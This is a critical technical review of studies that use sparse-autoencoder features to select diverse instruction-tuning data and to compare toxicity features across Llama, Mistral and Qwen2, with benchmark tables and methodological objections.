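Developers who have plenty of data can use SAE features to pick a smaller set. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, did this at Meta with an SAE of 131,072 latents trained on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their greedy method sorts examples by instruction length, longest first, and keeps each one that activates at least one feature not yet in the selection. If it reaches the end of the list before it has enough examples, it repeats the process on the remaining examples. A second method keeps examples whose features overlap with the selection by less than 80%.

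They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-13B on examples selected from two instruction datasets, Alpaca and WizardLM. The alternative selection methods were to choose the longest instructions, the longest responses, examples that add new topic tags (#InsTag), or examples whose embeddings differ from those of the examples already chosen. The table gives the share of IFEval instructions followed under the benchmark's more lenient scoring.

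| Dataset | Examples | Best alternative | Greedy | Overlap limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 35.4% | 44.9% | 37.4% |
| Alpaca | 3,000 | 43.3% | 43.7% | 42.9% |
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 42.0% | 39.0% | 43.7% |
| WizardLM | 1,000 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 41.3% |
| WizardLM | 3,000 | 46.2% | 51.0% | 44.2% |
| WizardLM | 5,000 | 47.7% | 48.2% | 48.4% |

Each SAE method beat the best alternative in four of the six rows, usually by less than two points. The largest gain is doubtful, because Yang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper 37.5% instead of 44.9% for what appears to be the same experiment. The 51.0% on WizardLM is more impressive, since training on all 70,000 examples gave 52.0%.

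On AlpacaEval, the model trained on the greedy selection of 5,000 WizardLM examples had a length-controlled win rate of 22.8%, compared with 9.6% for the best alternative and the 17.6% listed for WizardLM-70B, a much larger model. The gain is surprisingly large given that the same selection improved IFEval by only half a point, and it needs replication.

Length complicates all of these results because the number of active features in a text correlated at 0.92 with its length, and both methods consider the longest instructions first. Greedy selection beat choosing the longest instructions in five of six cases, so length probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But the team didn't compare either method with random selection.

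The overlap rule, as published, would hardly restrict the selection. It divides the number of features a new example shares with the selection by the total number of features in the selection. If the selection covers 1,000 features and a new example has 100, the overlap can't exceed 10%, so the example passes even if it adds nothing new. The method would then mostly pick the longest instructions. Its scores differ from those of the longest-instruction baseline, so the team's code may use a different rule.

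Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) provide the missing random control in *H-MSAE*, though only for their own method. They selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 collection, favouring examples that covered more SAE features but giving less weight to features already well covered. They also favoured high-quality examples and set quotas for length. Qwen3-8B averaged 61.6 across nine benchmarks when trained on their selection, compared with 57.3 for a random selection and 56.5 for all the data.

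Much of this gain seems to come from the controls for quality and length. With Qwen3-1.7B, removing both lowered the average score from 46.8 to 45.1. Random selection scored 43.3 in the main comparison, so coverage alone may account for roughly half of the improvement, although that comparison used a different training schedule.

Cui and colleagues also computed the effective rank of each selection's embeddings. Their own selection had the highest, at 158, but the random selection was nearly as high, at 156. MIG, the strongest competing method, had the lowest, at 149. High effective rank in the data is not enough for good results, and MIG did well without it.

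### Near-duplicate features distort the count

A coverage score counts every latent as a separate concept, but Pan, Wang and Lei report in *Beyond Sparsity* that SAE dictionaries often contain a lot of redundancy. They argue that the usual measures, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, don't detect it, and they propose measures of dictionary diversity. They also report that training SAEs with dropout makes the features more diverse and easier to interpret.

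Redundant SAE latents can give a less diverse dataset a higher coverage score. Suppose an SAE has 11 near-identical latents for theft and one latent for each of nine other kinds of harm. A dataset that covers only theft can activate 11 of the 20 latents, for a coverage of 55%. A dataset that covers the nine other harms activates nine latents, for a coverage of 45%.

Near-duplicate features also affect which examples developers choose. Greedy selection may keep a text because it activates a second copy of a feature already covered, and FAC-guided synthesis may produce several examples to fill one gap. Merging latents that nearly always activate together would reduce the problem, but it could also merge distinct concepts that often occur together.

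Neither the Meta team nor Li and colleagues report coverage after merging duplicate latents. Li's final results were fairly stable across dictionary sizes, with an AUPRC of 59.7% for 16,384 latents, 62.6% for 65,536 and 62.7% for 131,072. This suggests duplicates may not do much harm to the training data, but 80% coverage doesn't show that the data covers 80% of the relevant concepts.

### Toxicity features in three model families

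Li and colleagues also compared toxicity features in three instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o-mini rated features as clearly, probably or possibly relevant to toxicity, and Mistral-7B had the most at each level. Qwen2-7B had the fewest clearly relevant features, and Llama-3.1-8B was in between. They conclude that stronger safety training suppresses toxicity features, and that safety training was strongest in Qwen2 and weakest in Mistral.

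It isn't certain which features were counted, because they are called "activated" in the discussion but "missing" in the chart's caption. "Missing" would mean that they fire on the anchor texts but not on the seed data. A model could have many missing features just because the seed data suited it poorly.

Even if the counts are of active features, the explanation is weak. The team gives no independent measure of how much safety training each model received. The models also differ in developer, pretraining data and architecture. Each model needs its own SAE, and one SAE may use five latents for a concept that another represents with one. Depth is less likely to explain the difference in counts, because the features came from about halfway through each model (layer 16 in Llama and Mistral, layer 14 in Qwen2).

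The toxicity baselines don't fit well with the suppression explanation. Qwen2 had the fewest clearly toxic features but scored highest, at 51.4%, compared with 39.0% for Llama and 27.7% for Mistral. Information about toxicity was therefore easiest to use in the model where it was supposedly most suppressed. This makes sense if safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests so that it can refuse them.

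Comparisons of the same model before and after training also provide evidence against the idea that safety training suppresses toxicity features. Lee and colleagues found that DPO left GPT-2's toxic vectors in place and only reduced their activation. Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found that the features specific to the chat model included several for requests that it refuses. Safety training may still suppress some toxicity features, but a ranking of three unrelated models is very little evidence that it does.

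### Diverse data and diverse activations

FAC is computed with a fixed model and a fixed SAE, so it describes the dataset, not the activations of a model later trained on it. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured whether broader data made the trained model's activations less alike or raised their effective rank, so neither study shows that more diverse data makes a model's activations more diverse. Cui and colleagues also calculated effective ranks from a frozen model. The study of effective rank in Tülu did measure a model during post-training, but it didn't vary the diversity of the data.

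One of Li's experiments shows that training data can improve a model's performance without changing its activations. When the team froze Llama and trained only the final classification layer, FAC-guided data gave an AUPRC of 49.1%, compared with 45.4% for the best alternative. Any given text produced the same activations in both cases, so the 3.7-point gain came entirely from a better classifier.

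When training changes the whole model, more diverse data could even make some activations more alike. A toxicity classifier has to give the same answer to questions about burglary, heroin and cheating on exams. Training on all three may push the activations for these questions closer together in the last layers, while training on burglary alone would do less to make the model treat the other two the same way.
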